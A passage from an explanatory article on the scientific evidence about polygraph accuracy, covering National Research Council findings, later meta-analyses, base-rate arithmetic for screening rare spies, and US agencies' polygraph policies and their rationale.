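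The index is usually higher than the percentage of people whom the test classifies correctly, though the two are easily confused. The National Research Council calculated examples for a threshold at which the test is equally accurate for deceivers and truthful people, assuming that each group's scores follow a bell curve. With an index of 0.8, the test classifies 72.5 percent of each group correctly. With an index of 0.9, it classifies 81.8 percent correctly.

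Moving the threshold changes these numbers considerably. With an index of 0.8, a lenient examiner would fail 12 percent of truthful people and only 50 percent of deceivers, while a suspicious examiner using the same test could fail 88 percent of deceivers but would also fail half of the truthful people. The Council found that officials at the agencies it visited seemed barely aware that the threshold was a choice. It suspected that examiners might in effect be moving it anyway by making the session more or less friendly.

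### Results for specific incidents

The laboratory evidence came from 52 datasets covering 3,099 examinations. The volunteers were mostly university students, military trainees and people recruited at work or through employment agencies. A typical dataset had about 48 people, and only five had 100 or more. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the datasets scored between 0.81 and 0.91.

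The field evidence was much thinner. Seven datasets, covering 582 tests, met the committee's standards, and all came from the files of police forces or polygraph examiners. Their accuracy indexes ranged from 0.711 to 0.999, with a median of 0.89. The National Research Council could not statistically distinguish this median from the laboratory one.

These results show that the polygraph does better than chance with volunteers who have not learned countermeasures, but falls short of the near-perfect accuracy that some examiners claimed. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a test with an index of 0.86 and a balanced threshold classifies about 78 percent of people correctly.

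The results also varied widely. When about 10 percent of truthful people failed, sensitivity ranged from 43 percent in one study to 100 percent in another, compared with the roughly 60 percent expected from an index of 0.86. Even when about 30 percent of truthful people failed, sensitivity ranged from roughly 64 to 100 percent. Small samples explain part of this variation, but the Council concluded that there must also be real differences between the studies.

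The report could not identify what those differences were. Accuracy did not clearly vary with a study's quality, size or source of funding. Newer studies found no higher accuracy than older ones, and if anything slightly lower. The concealed information format had a median of 0.88, against 0.85 for the comparison question format, but the gap could easily be due to chance. An agency had no way to tell where in the range its own test would fall.

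### Results for screening

Only seven studies tried to measure the polygraph's accuracy in screening, and three of them did not meet the committee's standards. The Council discussed all seven because screening was the reason for the review.

Barland, Honts and Barger (1989) ran three experiments. In the first, the examiners used different questions and methods and missed 66 percent of the guilty. In the second, the researchers compared one examination about several issues with a series of examinations about one issue each. The examiners caught more of the guilty but had little success identifying which offence each person had committed. The third experiment retested some people from the first, so its results are hard to interpret.

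The Defense Department's polygraph school ran three studies of the Test for Espionage and Sabotage. One met the committee's standards. In that study, the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85 percent and a false positive rate of about 22 percent.

The way the school ran these studies probably made the test look more accurate than it was. The school told deceptive volunteers to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them, so if a confronted volunteer did not confess, the examiner could tell that the result was a false positive. The examiner then questioned the volunteer further to find an innocent reason for the reaction, and the researchers removed some of these people from the study. They did not look for similar reasons to remove deceptive volunteers who had failed the test.

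For example, suppose 30 of 100 truthful volunteers fail. If the researchers remove ten of those 30, the false positive rate drops from 30 percent to 22 percent (20 of 90), although the test has not improved. The school also had an interest in the result, since it had developed the test and trained the examiners who would use it.

Two small pilot studies of job-applicant screening, by Raskin and Kircher (1990) and by Honts and Amato (1999), also met the standards. In both, the polygraph was less accurate than in three-quarters of the studies the committee had analysed.

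Only one study covered real screening. Brownlie, Johnson and Knill (1998) examined 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. Examiners asked about traffic and felony convictions, bankruptcies, and marijuana use in the previous 30 days. The researchers could check many of the answers against public records and urine tests, a great advantage over a study of espionage. The accuracy index was 0.81.

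But these questions were much easier than those an intelligence agency asks. An applicant knows whether a court in Georgia has convicted him of a felony, whereas an officer may not know whether an old conversation counts as an unauthorised disclosure. Over three-quarters of the applicants lied in answering at least one question. The examiners judged the charts by general impression, so other examiners might have done better or worse. The study failed the committee's standards for this reason. The National Research Council guessed that the polygraph would be less accurate in other kinds of security screening.

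A separate review in the polygraph association's own journal, *A Comparative Analysis of Polygraph with other Screening and Diagnostic Tools* (Crewson, 2003), also suggests that screening is harder. It collected studies from 1986 to 2001 and put the sensitivity of polygraph screening in the field at 0.59, compared with 0.79 for medical screening tests. False positive rates may differ too.

### Examiners who could not identify the lie

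In several of the screening studies, examiners could tell to some extent who was lying but could not reliably tell which answer was the lie. This happened in the Barland, Honts and Barger study and in two of the Defense Department studies. Examiners did better in the Atlanta study and one other.

This counts against the theory behind the test, that a strong response to a question means the person lied when answering it. It also makes the interrogation after the test less useful. An examiner who asks only about the question with the strongest response may do no better than chance at finding the real problem. A spy might then satisfy the examiner by admitting to something minor.

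The Council advised agencies to train examiners to treat a strong response to one question as a possible sign of deception on any of them. Ames's session of 12 April 1991 may be an example of such a response, since he reacted to the question about foreign contacts but not to the one about espionage.

It was also unclear what the test was supposed to find. Of the first 2,000 people the Energy Department tested, 85 reacted and then admitted minor security violations, and the department cleared them all. The examiners seemed to count these 85 as successes. But senior officials said the programme was looking for serious breaches, which would make all 85 false positives unless some were hiding something worse.

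If minor violations do count, the examiners should also have counted the people who had committed one and passed. The National Research Council heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed at least one. The department could have interrogated a group of people who passed, as if they had failed, to see how many would make similar admissions. Without such a comparison, the 85 admissions are very little evidence of the test's accuracy.

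### Why the real figures are probably lower

The Council believed that even the results for specific incidents, from 0.81 to 0.91, overstated how accurate polygraphs would be in ordinary use. It based this partly on experience with medical tests, which seldom work as well in general use as in early trials. Researchers usually try a new test on clear cases, with skilled staff and well-kept equipment. Doctors then use it on patients who have milder disease or several diseases at once.

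Polygraph experiments have the same advantages. The examiners are usually better trained than those in the field, and everyone knows what counts as a lie. The test usually takes place soon after the mock crime, so the subjects haven't had years to forget it or get used to it. Ames, by contrast, had been spying for almost six years when he took his 1991 test.

The low stakes in a laboratory could bias the results in either direction, because higher stakes may strengthen the reactions of both guilty and innocent people. Only one of the laboratory studies had stakes that affected people's lives outside the experiment, and it was too small to settle the question.

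Field studies avoid some of these problems, but they usually depend on confessions to establish who was guilty. The committee accepted confessions as evidence of the truth because otherwise it would have had almost no field studies to review. But suspects who fail a polygraph are more likely to confess, so the cases researchers can confirm are disproportionately those in which the test was right.

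The National Research Council illustrated this with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass, so the true sensitivity is 67 percent. Police get confessions from 30 percent of those who fail, or 60 people, and from 10 percent of those who pass, or 10 people. A researcher who studies only the 70 people who confessed will find that 60 failed and report a sensitivity of 86 percent.

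Field examiners who expect a suspect to be guilty may also provoke stronger reactions. Having someone else score the charts later doesn't solve this, because the examiner's behaviour has already affected the recording.

Most of the money for polygraph research came from agencies that used the polygraph. The committee heard that some of these agencies had stopped researchers from presenting results or had removed people whose findings were unwelcome, mostly in the early 1990s. It didn't investigate these reports. Two agencies failed to supply unclassified studies it had requested. However, when the committee compared studies by source of funding, it found little difference in accuracy, although it admitted that the comparison was crude.

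The Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can distinguish lies from the truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". This conclusion applied only to people like those in the studies, who had no training in countermeasures. The Council saw no justification for assuming an accuracy index of 0.90 or more in practice, and many of its members would have set the limit considerably lower. It judged that accuracy in screening was almost certainly lower still, and too low to justify relying on the polygraph to screen federal employees, among whom spies are very rare.

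The committee also suggested how agencies could get better evidence. They could send actors to apply for sensitive jobs and see whether examiners caught the ones who were lying. Or they could show some examiners a chart recorded from a different person in another room. If those examiners did as well as examiners who saw the real chart, the polygraph was adding nothing to the interview. The committee found no experiment of this kind in a real testing programme.

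### The polygraph association's survey

In 2011 the American Polygraph Association published its own survey of the research, *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues. The association had ruled that from January 2012 its members must use techniques with published evidence of accuracy, and it wanted a list of those that qualified. The survey provides one, based on 38 studies that covered 3,723 examinations.

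They reported an accuracy of 0.89 for tests about a single issue and 0.85 for tests about several separate issues, the kind that agencies use for screening. For the Test for Espionage and Sabotage, the figure was 0.844 or 0.858, depending on how examiners scored it. These figures are the share of decisions that were correct after leaving out inconclusive results, so they don't measure the same thing as the National Research Council's figures, which look similar.

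About 11 percent of the single-issue tests were inconclusive. If 89 percent of the rest were correct, then about 79 percent of all the people tested got a correct result. Tossing a coin for each inconclusive case would raise this to about 85 percent. The comparable figure for the Council's median laboratory study is about 78 percent, so the association's survey was somewhat more favourable to the polygraph.

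The survey's six authors had a stake in its findings. All belonged to the association, and several were current or former officers or directors. One of them, the association's president, Pamela Shaw, described the reforms in her introduction as a way to "ensure our survival in the years ahead". Yet the survey warned that reliance on confessions, unpublished failures and studies by the inventors of a technique could all have made the polygraph look more accurate than it is.

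Two techniques appeared to be right more than 99 percent of the time, but the inventors of both had taken part in the supporting studies. For one technique, researchers at first sent the committee only the cases that the scorers had judged correctly. In a small study of the other, one of six truthful participants made a false confession, and the researchers dropped this person and reported perfect accuracy. Gougler and colleagues left both techniques out of their averages and concluded that the evidence did not support claims of near-perfect accuracy.

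The 0.85 figure is also weaker evidence about security screening than it appears. Some of the test formats behind it are also used to investigate different aspects of a known crime. The figure excludes results from volunteers whom researchers had told to use countermeasures, which would be the most relevant results for a trained spy.

### Honts against Iacono and Ben-Shakhar

The largest later review, by Honts and colleagues, covered 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions. More than 40 percent of the datasets appeared after the National Research Council had finished collecting studies. Honts and colleagues deliberately included weaker studies to test whether a study's quality and setting affected its results.

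Their main measure was the correlation between whether people were guilty and what the test showed, with inconclusive results counted as halfway between truthful and deceptive. The correlation was 0.69, which they converted to an accuracy index of 0.91, though they consider that index misleading. In 11 studies from the middle of the range, 86 percent of decisions were correct, excluding inconclusive results.

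Where a study had three possible outcomes, the Council calculated its results twice, counting inconclusive tests first as failures and then as passes. It also rejected studies that had dropped such tests without reporting them. Honts and colleagues therefore seem to misdescribe the Council's method when they argue that their own figure is conservative because it includes inconclusive results and the Council's did not.

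More importantly, the polygraph did better in the field (a correlation of 0.76) than in the laboratory (0.64). The paper takes this as evidence that higher stakes make the test work better, and that laboratory studies if anything understate its accuracy. That may be right, but the paper acknowledges that nearly all the field studies used confessions to decide who was guilty, and selecting cases this way would also raise the field results.

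Two studies did not rely on confessions. Both used paired testing, in which examiners test two people whose accounts contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong or lying. These studies had correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, compared with an average of 0.71 for field studies overall. If confessions had greatly inflated the other results, these two correlations would likely be lower. This is the best reply so far to the objection that confessions inflate measured accuracy, but it rests on two studies, and critics dispute the method.

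Iacono and Ben-Shakhar are the most prominent of those critics. In their 2019 review, they accept that the comparison question test does better than chance but argue that its error rate is unknown. They also accuse the test's supporters of misrepresenting the Council's findings as evidence of 90 percent accuracy. They have a point, because even with an index of 0.90, a balanced test would be right about 82 percent of the time, and the Council had warned against assuming an index that high.

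They also describe how a worthless test could look accurate in a field study. Suppose a test fails half of all guilty suspects at random, police interrogate only those who fail, and some of them confess. If researchers then study only the cases confirmed by confession, every guilty person in the sample will have failed the test, and its sensitivity will appear to be 100 percent.

Honts and colleagues dismiss this argument as an invention with no data behind it. They cite 42 peer-reviewed field studies, and true positives outnumbered false positives in all of them. But biased selection could produce the same pattern, so these studies don't answer the objection. The laboratory experiments answer it better, because they don't depend on confessions and still show that the polygraph detects lies better than chance.

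The two sides disagree more about whether anyone can estimate the test's error rate outside the laboratory than about whether it works at all. The critics have the stronger case on the error rate. In Honts's own data, about 93 percent of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, and the factors he tested explained little of it. His team warns that not every polygraph test is highly accurate.

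Both sides had a stake in whether the comparison question test was found to be accurate. Honts and his co-authors worked as examiners and expert witnesses, and one co-author, Mark Handler, also worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology. Handler edited the polygraph association's journal and helped write its 2011 survey. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar had argued against the test for decades, so a finding that it was accurate would have embarrassed them.

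The dispute has limited relevance for an agency looking for spies, because neither review provides an error rate for asking thousands of employees whether they have ever committed espionage. Honts and colleagues included only studies of focused issues, leaving out broad tests of job applicants. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar were also writing about forensic use.

### Experiments since 2024

Recent studies do not seem to provide one either. *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, an experiment published in 2026, included a polygraph test in the concealed information format. The examiners correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty people and 15 of 17 innocent people, or 88 percent of each group. With groups this small, the true rate for each could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 97 percent.

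The researchers had started with 39 people and excluded five whom the examiner suspected of using countermeasures, such as deep breathing or moving their fingers. Three of the five were guilty and two were innocent. A security agency could not leave such people out. If it treated all five as deceptive, it would catch 18 of the 20 guilty people but also accuse 4 of the 19 innocent ones, or 21 percent.

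Other researchers are trying to replace the examiner's judgement with software. *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* (2025) points out that tiredness, stress and political or religious bias can affect how an examiner reads a chart. Software could score charts more consistently, but its scores would still depend on what happened in the interview, and an innocent person's fear of a false accusation would still appear on the chart.

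## Why screening for rare spies fails even with a fairly accurate test

The chance that someone who fails a polygraph is a spy depends on the test's accuracy and on the base rate, the share of spies among the people tested. Loyal employees vastly outnumber spies, so even with a modest error rate, far more loyal employees fail than there are spies to find.

### The example of 10,000 employees

The National Research Council imagined an agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than it expected any agency to achieve. When the National Research Council released the report, Stephen Fienberg, the committee's chairman, pointed out that the example also assumes no spy uses countermeasures. The results depend on where the agency sets its threshold:

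| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Middle | 5 | 340 | 5 | 9,650 |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the strict setting, the agency has 1,606 people to investigate, and only about one in 200 is a spy. It can't use the polygraph charts to narrow the list, because everyone on it failed the test. At the lenient setting, it has only 41 people to investigate, but eight of the ten spies keep their access to secrets.

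The share of correct results is a misleading way to compare these settings. The test classifies about 84 percent of people correctly at the strict setting and 99.5 percent at the lenient one, even though the lenient setting misses most of the spies. An agency that passed everyone without a polygraph would be right 99.9 percent of the time and would catch no spies.

Senator Jeff Bingaman applied the strict setting to the Energy Department's own staff in *DOE Polygraph Program* (2003), the record of a hearing by the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. The department's polygraph rules at the time could have covered up to 20,000 people. Bingaman estimated that about 3,000 innocent employees would face further review, equal to almost half the population of Los Alamos National Laboratory.

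Nobody knows what fraction of employees are spies, and one in 1,000 may be an overestimate. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents it had employed in its history. If one employee in 10,000 were a spy, the strict setting would fail about 2,000 loyal employees for each spy it caught. Minor security violations are much more common, so a test for them would produce fewer false alarms for each violator it caught, but they are also much less important than spying.

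### Bayes' theorem and the two curves

Bayes' theorem gives the chance that someone who fails is a spy:

P(spy given fail) = P(fail given spy) × P(spy) / P(fail)

At the strict setting, the chance that a randomly chosen employee is a spy who fails is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008. The chance that the employee is loyal and fails is 0.16 × 0.999, or about 0.16. P(fail) is the sum of these, about 0.161, so the chance that someone who fails is a spy is 0.0008/0.161, or about 0.5 percent.

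The same numbers give the false positives for each spy caught. If p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the share of loyal people who fail, then:

false positives per spy caught = ((1 − p)/p) × (f/s)

Here (1 − p)/p is the number of loyal employees per spy, 999. The ratio f/s is 0.16/0.8, or one fifth, meaning that a loyal employee is one fifth as likely to fail as a spy. Multiplying the two gives about 200 loyal employees who fail for every spy who fails. The test does distinguish spies from loyal employees, but a fivefold difference in failure rates is too small to single out the spies when loyal employees are 999 times as common.

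To find f for a given accuracy index, the National Research Council used a standard model in which truthful people's scores follow one normal (bell-shaped) curve and deceivers' scores follow another of the same width, further to the right. If the centres of the curves are d standard deviations apart, the accuracy index is:

A = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The index is the chance that the difference between the scores of two people chosen at random is above zero. That difference also follows a normal curve, centred on d. The √2 is its standard deviation, which is larger than that of either score alone.

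An index of 0.90 requires d to be about 1.81. To catch 80 percent of deceivers, the agency must put the threshold 0.84 standard deviations below the centre of their curve, which is 0.97 above the centre of the truthful curve. About 16.6 percent of truthful people score higher than that. In symbols:

f = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − d)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. This gives about 1,657 loyal employees who fail, or 207 for each spy caught. The Council's table has slightly fewer, 1,598, because it rounds 16.6 percent down to 16. The National Research Council warned that such figures should not be taken literally, since it chose the model for its simplicity, but thought that any other credible model would give results of the same order of magnitude.

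With the threshold set to catch 80 percent of deceivers, the National Research Council calculated these numbers of false positives for each deceiver caught:

| Base rate | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 | A = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 | 634 | 741 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 | 63 | 73 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Raising a test's accuracy from 0.60, barely better than guessing, to 0.90 cuts false positives by a factor of about three and a half. Testing a group in which spies are ten times as common cuts false positives by a factor of about ten, without any change to the test.

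The arithmetic is the same for any test that screens for something rare, including a probe on an AI model. *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) applied Bayes' theorem to iBorderCtrl, an automated lie detector for screening travellers. In the developers' results, 24.45 percent of truthful people failed. At that rate, a border post that checked 10,000 honest travellers would flag about 2,445 of them.

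### How accurate the test would have to be

Suppose the agency wants to catch eight of the ten spies and will accept one false alarm for each spy caught. Then only 8 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or about 0.08 percent, can fail the test. The threshold must be 3.16 standard deviations above the centre of the truthful curve to fail so few loyal employees, and 0.84 below the centre of the deceivers' curve to catch eight spies. The centres must therefore be 4.0 standard deviations apart, more than twice the distance for an accuracy index of 0.90. This requires an index of Φ(4.0/√2), or about 0.998.

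One of the seven field datasets in the review had an index that high. According to the National Research Council, it came from the doctoral dissertation of a polygraph company's president, who had developed the version of the test he was evaluating. He reported no errors and seven inconclusive results in 122 criminal cases. The study had the usual problem of establishing guilt independently of the polygraph, so it is poor evidence that an agency's own staff could match this accuracy.

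Even a test with an index of 0.998 would fail many loyal employees if the agency chose the wrong threshold. If the agency set it to be equally accurate for spies and loyal employees, the test would classify about 97.7 percent of each group correctly. It would probably catch nine or all ten of the spies, but about 228 loyal employees would also fail.

### Why the same test looks better to the police

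The National Research Council also applied its hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. At the strict setting, 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent suspects fail, so 83 percent of those who fail are guilty. At the lenient setting, 1,000 guilty and 19 innocent suspects fail, so 98 percent of those who fail are guilty.

A police examiner could therefore find that the polygraph is usually right, then move to an intelligence agency and find that almost everyone who fails it is loyal. This could happen even if the examiner and the test were as good as before, because detectives had already ruled out many innocent people when they chose whom to test.

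Even if the field studies of criminal cases measure the polygraph's accuracy correctly, they don't show that most people who fail a screening test have done anything wrong.

### What a pass is worth

At the strict setting, 8,394 people pass and two of them are spies. The chance that an employee is a spy falls from 1 in 1,000 before the test to about 1 in 4,200 after a pass. At the lenient setting, 9,959 people pass and eight of them are spies, so the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,245. An official could truthfully say that more than 99.9 percent of the employees who passed were loyal, but 99.9 percent of all the employees who took the test were loyal.

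Agencies seem to have used lenient settings in practice. The National Research Council cited Defense Department figures for 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, in which 290 people, or 3 percent, reacted significantly or gave the examiner substantive information. If 3 percent of people fail a test with an accuracy index of 0.80, the test catches about a quarter of the spies. A pass would then reduce the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,290.

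When spies are rare, an agency has good reason to set a lenient threshold, because a stricter one harms many loyal people for each additional spy it catches. But a more lenient threshold also makes a pass weaker evidence of loyalty. An agency might sensibly choose a lenient threshold to spare its staff, and then mistakenly treat their passes as if they came from a strict one.

The Council's committee spoke with officials in several agencies, including the FBI, about their polygraph programmes. It concluded from these conversations that many people in counterintelligence believed that someone who passed was "cleared" of suspicion.

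That belief is more dangerous when the person is already under suspicion. In 1991 the CIA and FBI picked out 29 employees, including Ames, for closer attention. Suppose that exactly one of the 29 was a spy and that investigators had no reason to suspect any one of them more than the others. A pass at the strict setting would reduce a suspect's chance of being the spy from 1 in 29 to about 1 in 119. A pass at the lenient setting would reduce it only to about 1 in 36, too small a drop to justify ending an investigation of his finances. Ames was a stronger suspect than this example assumes, because he had unexplained money, and his pass was weaker evidence, because he had needed a retest.

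### Repeating the test

If one polygraph is not accurate enough, an agency might retest everyone who fails, as the CIA did with Ames. The National Research Council calls this serial testing.

Suppose the results of successive tests are independent, meaning that for spies and loyal employees alike, the result of one test doesn't change the chance of failing the next. Two tests at the strict setting would leave six or seven of the ten spies under suspicion, along with about 256 loyal employees. After four tests, about four spies and six or seven loyal employees would remain. The agency could investigate a group that small thoroughly, but most of the spies would have escaped.

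Passing repeatedly would also be stronger evidence that an employee is not a spy. At the strict setting, an employee who passed twice would have about a 1 in 17,600 chance of being a spy, and one who passed three times about 1 in 74,000.

Repeated polygraph tests of the same person are unlikely to give independent results. A loyal weapons scientist who reacts to any question about espionage will probably react again next week. Someone who has learned to control his breathing can use the same trick each time. Ames said that passing in 1986 made him more confident, so his first pass may have made his next one more likely.

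If the same people pass and the same people fail every time, repeating the test adds no information. The chance that an employee who has passed is a spy stays at about 1 in 4,200.

The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. Suppose that one of the two spies who passed was lucky, while the other does not react to questions about espionage. If a second test catches the lucky one and all the loyal employees who passed the first test pass again, the chance that someone who has passed twice is a spy is about 1 in 8,400. Further tests would not lower that chance, because the remaining spy will pass them all.

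The Council applied similar reasoning to Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI never tested. After his arrest, the FBI gave polygraphs to about 700 employees, and its director said that less than 1 percent had unresolved results. If a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 is set so that 1 percent of people fail, it catches about 13 percent of spies. Three independent tests would have had about a 34 percent chance of catching Hanssen. With an index of 0.90, each test catches about 30 percent of spies, and the chance over three tests rises to about 66 percent. The 34 and 66 percent estimates are too high if Hanssen would have passed each test for the same reason.

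An agency can also combine different checks and investigate anyone who fails at least one. If a polygraph and an independent check each caught 80 percent of spies and failed 16 percent of loyal employees, the agency would expect to catch nine or ten of the ten spies, but it would have to investigate about 2,940 loyal employees. Different checks are less likely than repeated polygraphs to go wrong for the same reason. For example, a spy who stays calm during an interview may still be unable to explain the money in his bank account.

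### Using a failed test only to start an inquiry

The Energy Department's main reply to this arithmetic came from its deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, who told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that a polygraph result alone should never cost an employee a job or access to information. He called this approach "defense in depth", with the polygraph as one tool among several, and pointed out that background checks miss people too. He also proposed cutting the number of people who had to take a screening test from as many as 20,000 to about 4,500.

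Testing fewer people would reduce the number of false positives, but it would not make any individual result more reliable. At the strict setting, about 720 of 4,500 loyal employees would still fail. If spies were no more common in this group, the test would still produce about 200 false positives for each spy caught.

The promise not to punish people for a failed test is more important, and the National Research Council had recommended the same policy. Doctors also use imperfect tests to decide whom to examine further. They may follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy, which is more invasive but more accurate. The Council objected that security agencies, unlike doctors, had no more accurate test to use after a failed polygraph. They had to rely on detailed investigations, which are expensive and can go wrong, as the FBI's long pursuit of Brian Kelley showed.

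The investigations would also have to be very accurate. Suppose they identified 80 percent of the eight spies who had failed at the strict setting, and wrongly accused only 1 percent of the 1,598 loyal employees who had also failed. The agency would then accuse six or seven spies and 16 innocent people.

Still, the Council's objection is less convincing for a spy who leaves other evidence. Harold Nicholson's polygraph results led investigators to his bank deposits and foreign trips, which were much stronger evidence than the charts. The polygraph worked in his case as McSlarrow hoped it would.

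But a follow-up investigation helps only with people who fail the test. McSlarrow accepted as "a certainty" that any screening polygraph would miss some spies. The National Research Council noted that agencies did not normally investigate people who passed, so the spies among them would not face the checks of bank records that exposed Nicholson.

An agency might therefore do better to check records first and use the polygraph afterwards. Suppose a check of everyone's finances and travel picks out 100 of the 10,000 employees, including eight of the ten spies. Spies make up 8 percent of this group, 80 times their share of the whole workforce. If the agency gives all 100 a polygraph at the strict setting, about six spies and 15 loyal employees will fail, or a little over two false positives for each spy caught. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the errors of the two checks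 being independent. The Council also found no research on whether the polygraph works better early or late in such a sequence.

The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) moved some way in this direction. The Council had objected to using polygraph results as the sole basis for decisions about access, and had also warned agencies not to count on screening tests to detect spies. The department had argued that the Council made only the first objection, but its final rule still stopped routine polygraph screening of applicants and employees without a specific cause. Instead, the department would first review a person's security file and other information it held, and require a polygraph if the review raised serious enough concerns about foreign connections. It also kept polygraphs for specific incidents, for some work with other agencies and, mainly as a deterrent,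 for employees chosen at random.

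## Why agencies still use the polygraph, and how vetting has changed

A polygraph test can deter people even if its charts are inaccurate. The National Research Council therefore distinguished a test's validity, or whether it detects deception, from its utility, or whether using it brings benefits such as confessions, deterrence or public confidence. Agencies that still use the polygraph have often defended it for its utility. When the Energy Department stopped routine polygraph screening in 2006, for example, it kept random tests as a deterrent.

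### Admissions

People admit things during polygraph examinations. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, found that National Security Agency officials who decided clearances cared more about these admissions than about the test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has given about 1,200 polygraph tests, thinks the polygraph is best used to prompt admissions. He said in Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) that some people had confessed before he attached the sensors.

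The defence agencies also argue that applicants leave a lot off their security forms. According to ClearanceJobs (2012), a recruitment site for people with clearances, a Defense Department report cited a 2004 study in which 38 percent of subjects had omitted reportable offences. An applicant who hides an old offence on the form may disclose it to a polygraph examiner.

But the 38 percent figure measures how much the forms miss rather than how much the polygraph adds. The Moynihan Commission reported that people also disclose a great deal in ordinary interviews and on questionnaires. A fair comparison would set a polygraph examination against an equally long and searching interview.

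The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily with a real polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is real. An agency could test this by randomly giving applicants a working polygraph, an inert one or a long interview, and checking their admissions against court records. If the two machines produced equally many true admissions, and both produced more than the interview, the agency would know that the benefit came from people's belief in the machine.

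The value of an admission also depends on its subject. Many admissions concern drug use or minor offences, and the Council found no evidence, or even an explicit theory, connecting such conduct with later disclosure of secrets. Agencies can also mishandle what they learn, as the CIA did with Edward Lee Howard's admissions. A series by the McClatchy newspapers accused polygraph staff at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, of bullying people and failing to report crimes those people disclosed.

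### Deterrence

Ames provided some support for the idea that the polygraph deters spies. He said he might not have begun spying if he had known a test was due within a year. If he was planning only a one-time swindle, as he claimed, the prospect of a test a few months later could plausibly have deterred him.

He said this after his arrest, about a choice he had made years before, and he later called the polygraph "junk science". But people can fear a test they don't trust. At the lenient setting in the National Research Council's example, two of ten spies fail, so a would-be spy who knew the odds would still face a one in five chance of failing and being investigated. That risk might deter a man who wants $50,000, though probably not an agent committed to a foreign government.

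The timing of a test also affects how well it deters spying. Ames took his 1986 test a year after he started spying, too late to deter him from starting, and passing it made him more confident. If an agency tests everyone every five years, a spy who has just passed also knows he probably has years before the next test. The Council thought random tests would probably deter people more than predictable ones, and Kyle McSlarrow, the deputy energy secretary, quoted this when he proposed random testing in 2003.

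No study has measured how much espionage the polygraph deters. The Council found no direct scientific evidence that the polygraph has utility of any kind. It had only indirect evidence that a technique will deter people and prompt confessions if they think it is likely to catch liars and that failing would have serious consequences for them.

In 2006 the National Science Foundation and the White House science office gave Congress a report that concluded that polygraphy "has preventative value as a deterrent". The report, which came from a series of workshops, also said that researchers needed more data on actual security breaches. It is better evidence of what the participants believed than of how the polygraph changes behaviour.

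Spies are so rare that an agency could halve espionage and not notice for decades. Researchers could more easily study a common violation, such as undeclared foreign travel. An agency could introduce random polygraphs in some offices but not others, and compare border records with what employees had declared. Fewer undeclared trips in the offices with polygraphs would show that the tests deter minor violations, but the result might not apply to spies, who have much more to gain than someone who hides a holiday.

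If the polygraph's deterrent effect depends on people overestimating the test, it may not last. The Council expected evidence against a technique's validity to eventually undermine its usefulness. Intelligence officers are among the people most likely to read that evidence, and some of them use polygraphs on their own agents.

### Overconfidence and the loss of staff

Overestimating the polygraph may make employees easier to deter, but it may also lead investigators to stop looking for a spy. The National Research Council pointed out that the two groups overlap, because security and counterintelligence officials take polygraphs too. An agency would have trouble persuading its staff that the test catches liars while persuading its security officers that a pass means little.

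The CIA's pause in the Ames inquiry in 1991 shows what can happen when investigators trust a pass. The Council feared that officials setting policy might make the same mistake, relaxing other precautions because employees had passed or spending money on polygraphs when it would do more good elsewhere. Senator Jeff Bingaman said that false confidence in the test "can be the real danger to national security". *The Limits of the Polygraph*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the polygraph can look scientific because it measures real bodily processes, and that overconfidence in its accuracy has encouraged new uses for it.

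Some supporters of the polygraph recognize its limits. In 2000 the Redmond Panel, a group of experts convened by the House intelligence committee, said that polygraph results were "not definitive" but still called the test an "essential element" of counterintelligence at the nuclear weapons laboratories. This position is reasonable if the polygraph adds something to the other checks, but the Council found essentially no evidence on whether it does.

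The Energy Department had also expected more from a pass than the panel's description justifies. Two of its three reasons for starting the programme in 1999 were that a polygraph could quickly settle doubts about an employee and that it could speed up temporary clearances. Both uses require a pass to be good evidence of loyalty.

An agency can also lose loyal staff because of the polygraph. The Council expected some skilled people to leave, or never apply, because of a false positive or to avoid the test. The Redmond Panel found that many laboratory employees had a "very negative" attitude to the polygraph. In 1999 the department cut a planned polygraph programme from 3,000 people to 800 after laboratory employees protested.

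Several hundred CIA officers' polygraph results remained unresolved after Ames's arrest, and some of those officers lost postings and promotions. This is better evidence of harm than protests, which don't show how many people resigned. The FBI may also have lost an applicant, George Maschke, to a false positive. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), he was a former Army interrogator and reserve intelligence officer who failed a polygraph when he applied to the bureau. He later founded AntiPolygraph.org, a website that campaigns against the test.

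### Policy after the 2003 review

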